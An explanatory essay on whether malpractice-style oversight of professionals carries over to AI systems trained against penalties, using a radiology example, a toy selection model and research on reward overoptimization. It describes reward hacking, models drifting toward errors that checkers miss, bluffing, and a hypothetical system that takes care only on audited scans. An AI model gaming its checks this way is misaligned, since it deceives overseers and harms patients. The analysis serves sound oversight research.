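# Whether Professional Oversight Regimes Survive Direct Optimization Against Them

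## How professions are overseen, and why the approach appeals for AI

Professional oversight is how a society holds doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to account for work that most of their clients cannot judge. Its best-known form is malpractice law, which lets an injured client sue a practitioner for careless work. Much of the remaining oversight comes from licensing boards, insurers and review by colleagues. Writers on AI have turned to these arrangements because AI systems increasingly take the expert's role, and the people overseeing them have less expertise than the systems do. It is unclear whether the arrangements would still work for AI, because developers build AI systems by a kind of trial and error that can favour whatever behaviour escapes the penalty.

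A small hospital might take X-rays and CT scans but employ nobody who can read them. It pays an outside radiologist, a physician who specialises in interpreting medical images, to read half of the scans, and a software firm to read the other half with an AI model. Both send back a few lines of text, which might report no abnormality or a shadow in the left lung that calls for another scan. The administrators can see that a report arrived on time and carries the right patient's name, but they cannot tell whether the lung has a shadow.

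Real hospitals have moved part of the way towards this. At Kettering General Hospital in England, an AI tool analyses the scan and the radiology team then decides whether to investigate, according to NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early*. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two devices that draft the whole chest X-ray report for a radiologist to review. If the trade-press account *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) is right, the company Vara won a European certification in September 2026 that lets its software report normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries with no radiologist looking at them.

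Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) named the biggest US public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, as a candidate for the same step. Its chief executive, Mitchell Katz, pressed for AI-led readings "without a radiologist" at a panel of hospital chiefs. According to TechSpot's *NYC hospital chief says AI could replace many radiologists if regulations change*, another speaker there said that a negative result for lower-risk patients is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. An administrator can act on that figure without being able to read a scan, but someone who could establish the true diagnoses had to produce it. Many radiologists are unpersuaded. In an informal poll by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 68.4% of respondents sided with a speaker who held that current models are not reliable enough to interpret chest X-rays alone.

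### The four steps of a malpractice claim

Suppose a radiologist reports a chest scan as normal, and a year later the patient learns that she has lung cancer and that a small tumour was visible on the scan. To recover money, she must prove four things, which *Medical Malpractice* (Paterick, 2022) discusses in turn.

She must show that the radiologist owed her a duty of professional care. That duty comes with the physician–patient relationship, which can also arise when a third party contracts on the patient's behalf, much as the hospital did here.

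She must show a breach, meaning that his reading fell below the standard of care, the conduct that a profession expects of a competent member. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025), a model jury instruction, defines that standard as the level of skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful practitioners of the same kind would use in similar circumstances. Because jurors are not trained to read scans, radiologists testify for each side about what a careful colleague would have seen, and the jurors decide whom to believe.

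Causation is often the hardest part. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened but for the error, and the harm must also be of a kind a reasonable physician could foresee. Paterick contrasts a surgeon who leaves an instrument in a patient's abdomen, where the link to the later abscess is plain, with a physician who is slow to diagnose an aggressive cancer, where the delay may have changed nothing. A missed lung tumour raises the same difficulty as the slow diagnosis, and the patient loses unless the court finds that the miss more probably than not caused the harm.

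Finally, she must show damage, such as the cost of treatment, lost income or pain. Damages are meant to compensate her, and courts rarely add a punitive sum, which they reserve for conduct that is reckless or worse. Paterick's example of gross negligence is a surgeon who operates while drunk.

Because the patient must prove all four, a radiologist is never held liable for much of his bad work. He can skim a hundred scans of healthy chests without consequence. If he misses a tumour, it may never be discovered, or it may be discovered when nobody can say what an earlier diagnosis would have changed. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) observes that in English law even strong claims often fail for lack of proof, because the doctor has information that the patient does not.

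Other institutions cover part of the gap. A licensing board decides who may practise, based on examinations and supervised training, and can later suspend or revoke the licence. An insurer pays most damages, so the individual bears less of the loss, though it may raise the premium or refuse cover after repeated claims. Committees of physicians review their colleagues' cases and can recommend that a hospital withdraw a doctor's permission to work there. Some radiology departments also have a second reader re-examine a sample of past scans. This is unusual because someone competent checks work that has not yet gone visibly wrong, whereas a lawsuit starts from an injury.

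According to *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2020), liability is meant to compensate patients, provide corrective justice and deter carelessness. Deterrence is the purpose that matters for AI, but it is doubtful that liability achieves it. Most of the 37 studies in the review found no association between the risk of a lawsuit and the quality of care.

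### What the standard of care measures

A malpractice court decides only whether work fell below a minimum standard. In *Pike v. Honsinger* (1898), the New York Court of Appeals ruled that a physician needs the learning and skill that physicians in his locality ordinarily possess. *Restates the Law Relating to Malpractice*, a notice of the ruling from that year, records that he need not match the gifts of "a few men of rare endowments". California jurors hear a similar rule today. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 506. Alternative Methods of Care* (2024), a practitioner who chose one medically accepted method is not necessarily negligent just because another accepted method would have been the better choice.

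English courts reached a similar position in two cases that Berz describes. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electro-convulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Medical practice on these precautions varied, and the defendants were not held liable because a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent. *Bolitho* (1997) made explicit that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can still reject a practice that experts defend.

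The profession, then, largely sets its own minimum standard. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US law and influence state courts without binding them, defined reasonable medical care as what comparable practitioners consider competent. Nikolic (2026), in *Regarded as Competent*, explains that the drafters left the standard to professionals because lay jurors cannot evaluate medical methods from scratch, a reason that bears directly on AI. But professional acceptance can shelter poor practice. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a surgeon uses an older tourniquet technique that, on the plaintiff's evidence, damages nerves. He is not in breach, because a respectable minority of competent physicians still uses it. Nikolic does not claim that this result is wrong, but he criticises the drafters for never saying what should happen when the minority persists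 despite strong evidence of avoidable harm. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice in any case.

Paterick notes an exception to the need for expert testimony when the substandard care is plain to a layperson. His classic examples are surgery on the wrong part of the body and instruments left inside the patient. These are egregious failures, gross enough that an overseer can recognise them without being able to rank good work.

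### Why this looks attractive for AI

If an AI model read scans better than every radiologist, all its overseers would be in the position of the hospital administrators. AI has not reached that level throughout medicine. Berz cites a study of 2,100 realistic case descriptions in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors, but also tests in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Still, the trend is clear enough that people are asking how anyone would supervise such a system, a problem AI researchers call scalable oversight.

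Economists studied what goes wrong when one party delegates work to another well before modern AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this principal-agent theory to AI systems and repeats the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that people hire an agent for his specialised knowledge, so they can never hope to check his performance completely. The blogger yondonfu, in *Supervising unreliable experts*, is optimistic about the same problem. Organisations have long supervised people who know more than their managers, through reporting lines, peer review, exercises in which colleagues attack a plan, and reviews after the event. Yondonfu thinks much of this should carry over to AI models, and that supervisors learn enough along the way to ask better questions.

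The minimum standard in malpractice law has a more specific appeal because it requires so little of the overseer. A hospital that cannot tell which of two excellent scan readings is better may still notice that a patient with a clean report had a large tumour, and it can penalise only such failures. If penalties for egregious failures keep doctors careful even when nobody is checking, they might do the same for an AI system.

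The analogy with AI weakens where oversight depends on expert peers. Laypeople can recognise only a small class of malpractice unaided, and courts rely on other experts to identify the rest. No human peer could testify about a model that outperformed every human reader, so another AI system would have to do it. Human reviewers may also get worse at the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes reviewers who lose their first-hand command of the work as the system takes over more of it, which is the reverse of what yondonfu expects.

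Malpractice law would not apply to the model either. Tobey recounts in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that US courts have almost always refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards that bind doctors and lawyers. The remaining options are to put pressure on the firm that sells the model or to apply a sanction during the model's training. A sanction here is any penalty that follows a detected failure, such as damages, the loss of a licence or, for an AI system, a negative score in training. Kolt doubts that conventional penalties suit AI systems, which have no evident interest in money and often fail from incompetence more than disloyalty. This is a fair objection to fines, but not to a negative score in training, which changes the model whether or not it cares about anything.

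### How training applies a penalty

The model in the hospital is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which turn an input such as a scan into probabilities over possible outputs such as reports. Its policy is the behaviour that results: what it tends to do in each situation. The reward is the score that training attaches to an output, high for a report that matches the confirmed diagnosis, say, and negative for a missed tumour. A gradient update is the small change to the parameters that follows. For each parameter the training program calculates which way to nudge it so that the output becomes more likely. It nudges that way if the reward beat a baseline and the opposite way if it fell short. In its simplest form the rule is

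θ_new = θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(report | scan)

where θ stands for the parameters, π for the policy, r for the reward, b for the baseline (often the average reward), and α for a small step size. The term ∇ log π gives the direction in which the report becomes more likely. Developers repeat the step over a great many outputs.

Developers often have no confirmed diagnosis to score against, so they train on human judgments instead. They show people two outputs for the same input, ask which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers. A common choice sets the probability that a judge prefers report A to report B at 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the reward model's scores for the two reports. Developers fit the model by finding scores that make the judges' actual choices likely. These scores then serve as the reward. A report scores high by looking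 better to the judges, so its score reflects its quality only as far as the judges can recognize quality.

The radiologist knows about lawsuits before he ever faces one, and he decides how carefully to read scans by imagining what a trial would do to him. After that, he reads most scans without thinking about the courts. Training a model does not depend on such foresight. The program has the model produce many reports, scores them, and makes the penalised kinds rarer. Suppose the model tends to neglect the edges of the image, and the judges scoring the reports never look there. No penalty discourages the habit, and if it also happens to produce cleaner-looking reports, each round of updates strengthens it. This can happen without anyone, including the model, intending it.

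A process optimizes directly against an oversight regime when its score includes the regime's own sanction, because the search then keeps whatever avoids that sanction. Whether this happens to the hospital's model depends on the firm. It may feed complaints straight into the reward. It may instead use them only to choose between versions of the model, which is a slower form of the same selection, or it may hold some checks back and never train on their results.

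### The objection and two replies

The objection to applying professional oversight to AI is that malpractice law and similar mechanisms work, to the extent they do, because of facts about the people they govern that may not hold for AI systems. The objection has four parts.

Whenever a sanction is part of a model's reward, developers do something close to making thousands of slightly different copies of the model and keeping those that avoid the sanction. Radiologists are selected for avoiding lawsuits only weakly, if at all.

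Radiologists also share most of their overseers' values. A decent radiologist would mind missing a tumour even if no one ever found out, so conscience and a sense of identity can discourage failures that no court will see. A model may have acquired something similar in training, or it may only have learned to produce what its judges approve of.

The radiologist also has a reputation to protect, since a scandal could end his referrals from colleagues and decades of future income. The firm that sells the model has a reputation too, but the model has no career of its own.

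The remaining part is the capability gap, or how far the overseen party exceeds the overseer in the relevant skill. The gap between a radiologist and the colleague who testifies against him is modest, but an AI system that read scans far better than any human could make errors that no available witness would recognise.

These parts call for different remedies. If selection is the only problem, developers might fix it by keeping some sanctions out of training. That would do little about a gap so wide that nobody can detect the failure. Better witnesses might detect it, but they would not give the model a conscience.

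One reply is that professionals also game their regimes, meaning that they improve their standing under a measure without improving what it stands for. Nikolic describes a loop in which doctors adopt defensive practices to protect themselves in court, the practices become customary, and the custom then raises the legal standard. Societies have kept malpractice law all the same. On this view, reward hacking, in which a trained AI system games the reward or test people use to judge it, is a familiar problem that calls for familiar remedies. But the reply succeeds only if professional gaming has been roughly as intense as the gaming that training produces, and if the regimes withstood it for reasons that also apply to AI.

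The other reply is that AI differs from the professions only in degree. Hospitals and licensing boards also select people, partly on their record of complaints. Conscience and concern for reputation vary from doctor to doctor, and a specialist already knows far more than a juror. If so, more frequent checks or heavier sanctions might make up for the differences. An opponent can accept that the differences are of degree and still doubt that these measures would be enough, because a regime that copes with a few practitioners who work around it may fail against a process that tries a very large number of workarounds and keeps the ones that succeed. Much then depends on how quickly the regime's protection weakens as optimization pressure rises, meaning that the search for better-scoring behaviour becomes stronger and more frequent.

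## How selection against a penalty favours the errors a checker misses

How quickly a penalty weakens depends on how training affects the failures that are rarely penalized. A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates the mechanism.

Suppose an AI system handles each scan in one of three ways. Usually it does careful work. Sometimes it takes a visible shortcut, such as leaving out a required part of the report, which the hospital notices nine times in ten. And sometimes it takes a hidden shortcut, such as ignoring the edges of the image, which comes to light one time in a hundred. Either shortcut earns a gain g over careful work, perhaps because the judges who score the reports like shorter or cleaner text. A detected shortcut costs a penalty P. If d is the probability of detection, the expected penalty is d times P. There may also be an intrinsic cost m, which the wrongdoer bears whether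 or not anyone notices. The net gain from a shortcut is then

g − dP − m

and careful work has a net gain of zero.

Each round of training multiplies the share of every behaviour by exp(s × net gain), where s is the step size, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Behaviours that do better than average become more common and the rest become rarer, as under the gradient updates described earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same reweighting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

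Let g = 1, P = 5, m = 0 and s = 0.5, and let careful work start with 98% of cases and each shortcut with 1%. The visible shortcut has a net gain of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, so each round cuts its weight to about a sixth. The hidden shortcut has a net gain of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so each round multiplies its weight by about 1.6.

| Round | Careful work | Visible shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Detected violations, as a share of all cases |
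|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.91% |
| 3 | 95.9% | 0.005% | 4.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 90.1% | near 0 | 9.9% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 45.9% | near 0 | 54.1% | 0.54% |
| 20 | 0.7% | near 0 | 99.3% | 0.99% |

Detected violations fall by 95% in three rounds because the visible shortcut has almost disappeared, so hospital administrators would see the early rounds as a success. After ten rounds, detected violations are still well below the starting level, although the system now ignores the edges of more than half its scans. They don't rise above the starting level until round 15, and by then the system handles just 7% of cases carefully.

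An audit before training would not have protected the hospital either. It would have correctly shown that the hospital detects about 45% of all violations, but an administrator who applied that rate after round 10 would estimate that 1.2% of cases contain a violation, when the true figure is 54%. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that developers use to train robots, makes the general point that a checker's measured accuracy stops holding once training optimizes against it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect AI-written research to drift in the same way, towards the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

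### When a penalty deters

A shortcut stops spreading only when its net gain falls below zero, so for any d above zero the penalty has to satisfy

P > (g − m) / d

A penalty of 1.2 would be enough for the visible shortcut, but P must exceed 100 for the hidden one. A penalty of 50, ten times the original, still leaves a net gain of 0.5, and the hidden shortcut overtakes careful work after about 18 rounds instead of 10. The hospital could also keep P at 5 and raise detection, but it would have to catch more than one hidden shortcut in five. If d is zero, the expected penalty is zero however large P is.

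Unlike the penalty, an intrinsic cost applies whether or not the shortcut is detected. With m = 1 and the original penalty, the hidden shortcut has a net gain of 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05, so its share falls from 1% to about 0.8% in ten rounds. An intrinsic cost larger than g would stop even an undetectable shortcut from spreading.

A doctor's conscience affects each decision, so it belongs in the net gain. A trained AI system might also start out reluctant to take the shortcut, but the basic update adjusts its behaviour according to reward. If the reward doesn't reflect that reluctance, its only effect in the toy model is to lower the shortcut's starting share. Cutting the hidden shortcut's starting share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, delays its takeover by only about ten rounds.

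The step size s does not appear in the condition, so it affects how fast a behaviour spreads but not whether it spreads. With s = 0.01, the hidden shortcut would still account for only 1.1% of cases after ten rounds and would need about 480 rounds to overtake careful work. A profession under weak selection and an AI system in intensive training could therefore face the same incentive to cut corners, even if only the AI system had visibly started to do so.

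### Economists on punishment and measurement

The inequality comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. Some people therefore become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, though their basic motivation may be the same. Becker mainly wanted to know how much society should spend on enforcement. Because catching offenders is expensive, the level of crime that minimises society's total loss is above zero, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*. The state aims for that level by choosing the punishment and the probability of conviction.

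In the toy model only the product of d and P matters, which is a reason to raise P, since a heavier penalty usually costs less than more inspection. Becker reports, however, that people with judicial experience commonly think a change in the probability of punishment affects the number of offences more than a change in its severity. He adds that none of the prominent theories of crime helped explain why.

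Becker's offender and the radiologist who imagines a trial both act on their beliefs about the chance of being penalised, so a doctor who overestimates the risk of a lawsuit will be more careful than the true odds justify. The training update depends only on penalties actually imposed, so a reputation for strictness has no effect on it. If the hidden shortcut makes up 1% of cases and the hospital detects 1% of those, one output in 10,000 is penalised for it.

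In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, some of which his employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for his effort, a strong reward for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest, so the employer may do best to reward the measurable tasks only weakly or to pay a fixed wage. A standard example is a teacher who is paid by test scores and neglects whatever the tests leave out. In the hospital's case, a large bonus for fast, tidy reports raises g, the gain from ignoring the edges of the scan, and so raises the penalty needed to deter it.

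Weak incentives are a remedy only if the agent will do some decent work anyway, and Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employee on a fixed wage will make some effort. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to withhold reward on tasks that nobody can judge well and rely on whatever habits earlier training has left. Whether that is wise depends on the habits. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) make the related point that a designer cannot write a complete reward, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract, so even a system that optimizes well may be optimizing something the designer did not want.

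### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The hospital audit's failure is a case of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the toy model, the regularity is that about 45% of violations are detected, and it holds until training puts pressure on the number of detected violations.

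*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce such a collapse. The most basic is called regressional. If a measure equals the true goal plus random noise, selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest players will tend to be less skilled than their height suggests.

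Regressional error alone need not make things worse. When quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the fraction of each measured gain that is real equals

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If true quality and the checker's error vary equally, half of every measured improvement is real, and true quality keeps rising however hard one selects. This result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, a higher score can go with lower true quality among the top-scoring cases.

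Extremal Goodhart happens when selection leads to conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. A relation between its readings and storm damage, learned in ordinary weather, would fail in a hurricane. The toy model fits this description best, because half the violations were visible when the hospital made its estimate, and training moved the system to a mixture in which almost none were.

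In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure without affecting the goal it is meant to track, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. A hospital that made complaints harder to file would likewise lower its complaint rate without improving care.

The adversarial form requires another party with its own aims. In the story that gave the cobra effect its name, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An AI system would be an example if it worked out which scans the auditors re-read and took care only with those. The toy model doesn't include such reasoning, so it may understate what a capable system could do. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the mechanisms often occur together.

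### True quality rises, then falls

The toy model also shows a small version of a pattern that researchers have measured. Its share of careful work first rises, from 98% to 98.2% after one round, because the visible shortcut disappears faster than the hidden one grows, and then it falls. If the visible shortcut had started at 10% and the hidden one at 0.1%, careful work would have risen from 89.9% to 99.5% by round three before falling, so an overseer who stopped at round three would have kept that gain.

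Researchers had often seen an AI system's true performance fall while its measured performance kept rising, but human judgments are expensive and nobody had measured the effect carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against one of the small reward models and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimization.

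They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats. The toy model's mixture after ten rounds is about 1.8 nats from its starting point, roughly as far as best-of-16 sampling moves a policy.

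Let x be the square root of that divergence and Q the gold score relative to the start. The fitted curves were

best-of-n: Q = x (a − b x)

reinforcement learning: Q = x (a − b log x)

Here a reflects how much optimization helps at first and b how quickly that benefit declines, and both values differ between methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at x = a / 2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, beyond which the optimized policy is worse than the untrained one. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at x = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. But Gao and colleagues warn against comparing distances between methods, because reinforcement learning moves a policy much further for the same improvement.

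The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when tested at n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so a better judge allowed more optimization before quality fell. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which suggests that larger policies do not overoptimize sooner, though only two sizes were compared.

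Using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall already present in the coefficient a to regressional error, and the eventual decline, governed by b, mostly to extremal error. They did not expect adversarial behaviour because their models were too weak for it, and they caution that the curves may break down for systems capable of it. Human judges may also prefer work that only looks good, a source of error that matters for professional oversight and that their gold judge left out.

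Researchers have also found this rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in methods that learn from human comparisons without building a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained models against lists of grading criteria, the true score on unfamiliar medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the measured score climbed to 72%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the result on policy size, since exploitation of a weak checker rose by about 25 percentage points in each of the models tested, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

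Selecting on an imperfect measure does not always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy which overstates every output by the same amount still ranks outputs perfectly, so selecting on it does no harm. It also reports a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of selection among finished outputs, in which true quality could improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the measure's errors favour the behaviours that optimization promotes. In the toy model they do by design, because the penalty misses exactly the shortcut that is rewarded.

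Aouad and colleagues have added what the 2022 curves lacked, a rule for how the amount of human judgment limits the peak. Suppose the judges have made M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its starting point. The achievable gain in true quality then grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

The square root of K matches the early part of the 2022 curves, and log M sets an upper limit on it. If the policy moves much past that limit, the extra movement only exploits the proxy's mistakes. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality for the smallest proxy, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The predicted form also fit, though somewhat less closely, when a third of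 the labels were wrong.

Under this rule, 500 times as many judgments raise the ceiling by only about 40%, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to oversee a heavily optimized system by collecting more complaints or reviews of the same kind. But the rule still needs testing under real conditions, because the experiments used no human judges and selected or reweighted outputs without training a policy.

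### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model can only rescale behaviours that already occur, so a shortcut that starts at zero stays there. Whether real training discovers a shortcut depends on exploration, meaning the variety of outputs the system tries. Rarity alone gives little protection in the model, where a hidden shortcut that starts at one case in a million overtakes careful work after about 29 rounds instead of 10. But a training run that samples too few outputs might never produce the shortcut, and then the regime would hold for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

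The toy model also omits generalisation, the way training on some cases changes behaviour on others. It treats the shortcuts as separate, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for everything. Generalisation could help the overseer, if punishing the visible shortcut taught the system to be careful in general, but it could also work against him.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured such effects. In one of their tasks, a language model had to judge whether a short program was correct. It could call the program buggy and supply an input that made it fail, which a test could confirm. Or it could call the program correct and receive a reward without any check, so bluffing about a buggy program was always rewarded. The simple prediction, which resembles the deterrence condition, is that honesty should survive if the reward for a confirmed bug, multiplied by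 the model's success rate at finding one, exceeds the guaranteed reward for the bluff. Across seven set-ups covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above that threshold ended in bluffing.

The results departed from the simple prediction because of effects the toy model ignores. Training rewarded the verdict "correct" on correct programs, which also made the models more likely to give that verdict on buggy ones. Runs just above the threshold therefore moved towards bluffing before they recovered. Rewarding honesty too much caused the opposite error. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was three times that for bluffing, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

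Some runs slightly below the threshold survived because the models became better at finding bugs during training, which increased the reward from honest work. In a control that gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed. The gain from a shortcut is therefore not a fixed number like g, and an overseer can lower it by making good work easier.

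Generalisation can make hidden errors more common even when they earn no extra reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Both kinds of accepted answer earn the same reward, so in the toy model their ratio would never change. Ordinary gradient updates can change it, because an update that makes correct answers more likely may increase the probability of accepted errors by a larger proportion. In the simplest case, where the policy has one parameter each for correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, the paper's condition means that whichever accepted kind is already more common increases relative to the other.

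They also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record, because the prompts, outputs and checker's verdicts have the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Evidence about correctness has to come from somewhere else, such as an audit by someone who knows the right answer. The proof assumes that the checker stays fixed.

Finally, the toy model assumes that careful work never draws a penalty, and real sanctions are noisy. A patient may complain about a tumour that no reader could have seen. If careful work draws the penalty with probability f, the condition for deterring a shortcut becomes

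(d − f) P > g − m

For the hidden shortcut, where d is 1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% doubles the required penalty from 100 to 200. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, no penalty is large enough, because the checker penalises careful and careless work equally often.

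## How much of doctors' good conduct the threat of a lawsuit explains

A penalty deters shortcuts only if careless work leads to it noticeably more often than careful work does. A study of New York hospitals gives a rough idea of how often each leads to a malpractice claim.

### How rarely negligence leads to a claim

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients who had been in hospital in New York State in 1984 with statewide data on malpractice claims. A review of the same records had identified injuries caused by medical care and judged which were due to negligence. Of the 280 patients injured by negligence, 8 filed a claim. Weighted to represent the state, the share who filed was 1.53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

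Localio and colleagues estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries statewide and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. The share of negligent injuries that led to a claim was far lower than the 13% these totals imply, because most claims in the sample concerned events that did not count as negligent injuries. Some patients may sue just to learn whether anyone was negligent, according to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*.

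The detection probability d is therefore about 1.5%, close to the 1% assumed for the hidden shortcut in the toy model. Only 0.13% of all patients filed a claim, so a negligently injured patient was about 12 times as likely to claim as the average patient. If 0.13% stands in for the false-alarm rate, and any claim counts as the penalty, the penalty has to be about 70 times as large as the temptation to deter the shortcut. For a shortcut that saves ten minutes, that is about twelve hours of trouble, and almost any lawsuit would cause more.

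This calculation overstates how much the law deters negligence, because it covers only negligence that injured somebody. If one skipped check in a hundred harms a patient, the penalty has to be a hundred times larger to deter skipping. That is about 1,200 hours, or thirty weeks of full-time work.

How much a claim hurts the doctor is also uncertain. Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, point out that insurers typically do not adjust a doctor's premium to his own record of claims, so his immediate financial risk is small. But he cannot insure against other harms, such as distress and damage to his reputation, and these may be considerable. Sage and Underhill, in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, write that many physicians regard a malpractice claim as a quasi-criminal accusation.

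### Whether more liability brings better care

Other researchers have avoided this arithmetic by comparing the quality of care where doctors face more and less risk of a lawsuit. The 2020 review *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, by Mello and colleagues, covers 37 such studies published between January 1990 and November 2019. Their measures of risk include insurance premiums, the number and size of paid claims, jury awards, and tort reforms, which are state laws that make lawsuits harder to bring or less lucrative. The studies' designs varied too much to combine the results into a single estimate, so the reviewers assessed each study separately. Some studies appear in more than one row below.

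| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability risk | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Patient deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even the right-hand column gives mostly weak support, since the reviewers called the evidence on births and deaths limited, and the five studies in the last row found associations only in some of their analyses. The reviewers concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. But counting studies this way does not distinguish those too small to detect an effect from those that showed there was none.

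In an editorial accompanying the review, Sage and Underhill found its answer convincing but gave reasons why the studies might have missed some deterrence. One is that doctors know little about the law. They form their beliefs about lawsuits from rumours, colleagues' anecdotes, trends in insurance premiums and political campaigns, and those beliefs barely respond to real differences in legal risk. If a state makes lawsuits harder to win and its doctors don't notice, they have no reason to change their behaviour. The review pooled subtle legal changes like this with claims and premiums, which may have biased it towards finding no deterrent effect.

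Sage and Underhill also question the direction of cause and effect. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of risk included the frequency of claims, their cost or the cost of insurance, all of which can rise because doctors have been negligent. If careless doctors attract lawsuits and lawsuits make doctors more careful, the two effects partly cancel out in the data. This problem affects studies of tort reform less.

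A more important gap for the AI analogy is that nearly all these studies compare more liability with less, and few include a group with none. If every American doctor greatly overestimates the risk of being sued, the threat could be keeping all of them careful even though a comparison between states would show no effect.

Frakes and Jena tried to separate the penalty for a breach, which they compare to the fine for speeding, from what the law requires, which they compare to the speed limit. Many states once judged a doctor against the custom of local physicians, and about 16 of them switched to a national standard during the period studied. Because medical practice varies widely between regions, the switch raised the legal standard in states with poor care and lowered it in states with good care. In the draft, they used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008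 to track cancer screening, injuries to mothers during childbirth, admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, and deaths in hospital after events such as heart attacks.

Quality rose towards the legal standard of care where that standard was raised, but did not fall where it was lowered. The size of the damages seemed to matter little, since the estimated effects on quality were close to zero, with fairly narrow margins of error, when states capped damages for pain and suffering. The published version, Frakes and Jena (2016), claims only that care may improve when the standard rises.

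Frakes and Jena explain why the result on damage caps is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers disagree about whether caps reduce the number of lawsuits. Also, if courts require only what the profession already does, the penalty affects a few outliers and is unlikely to change average care much.

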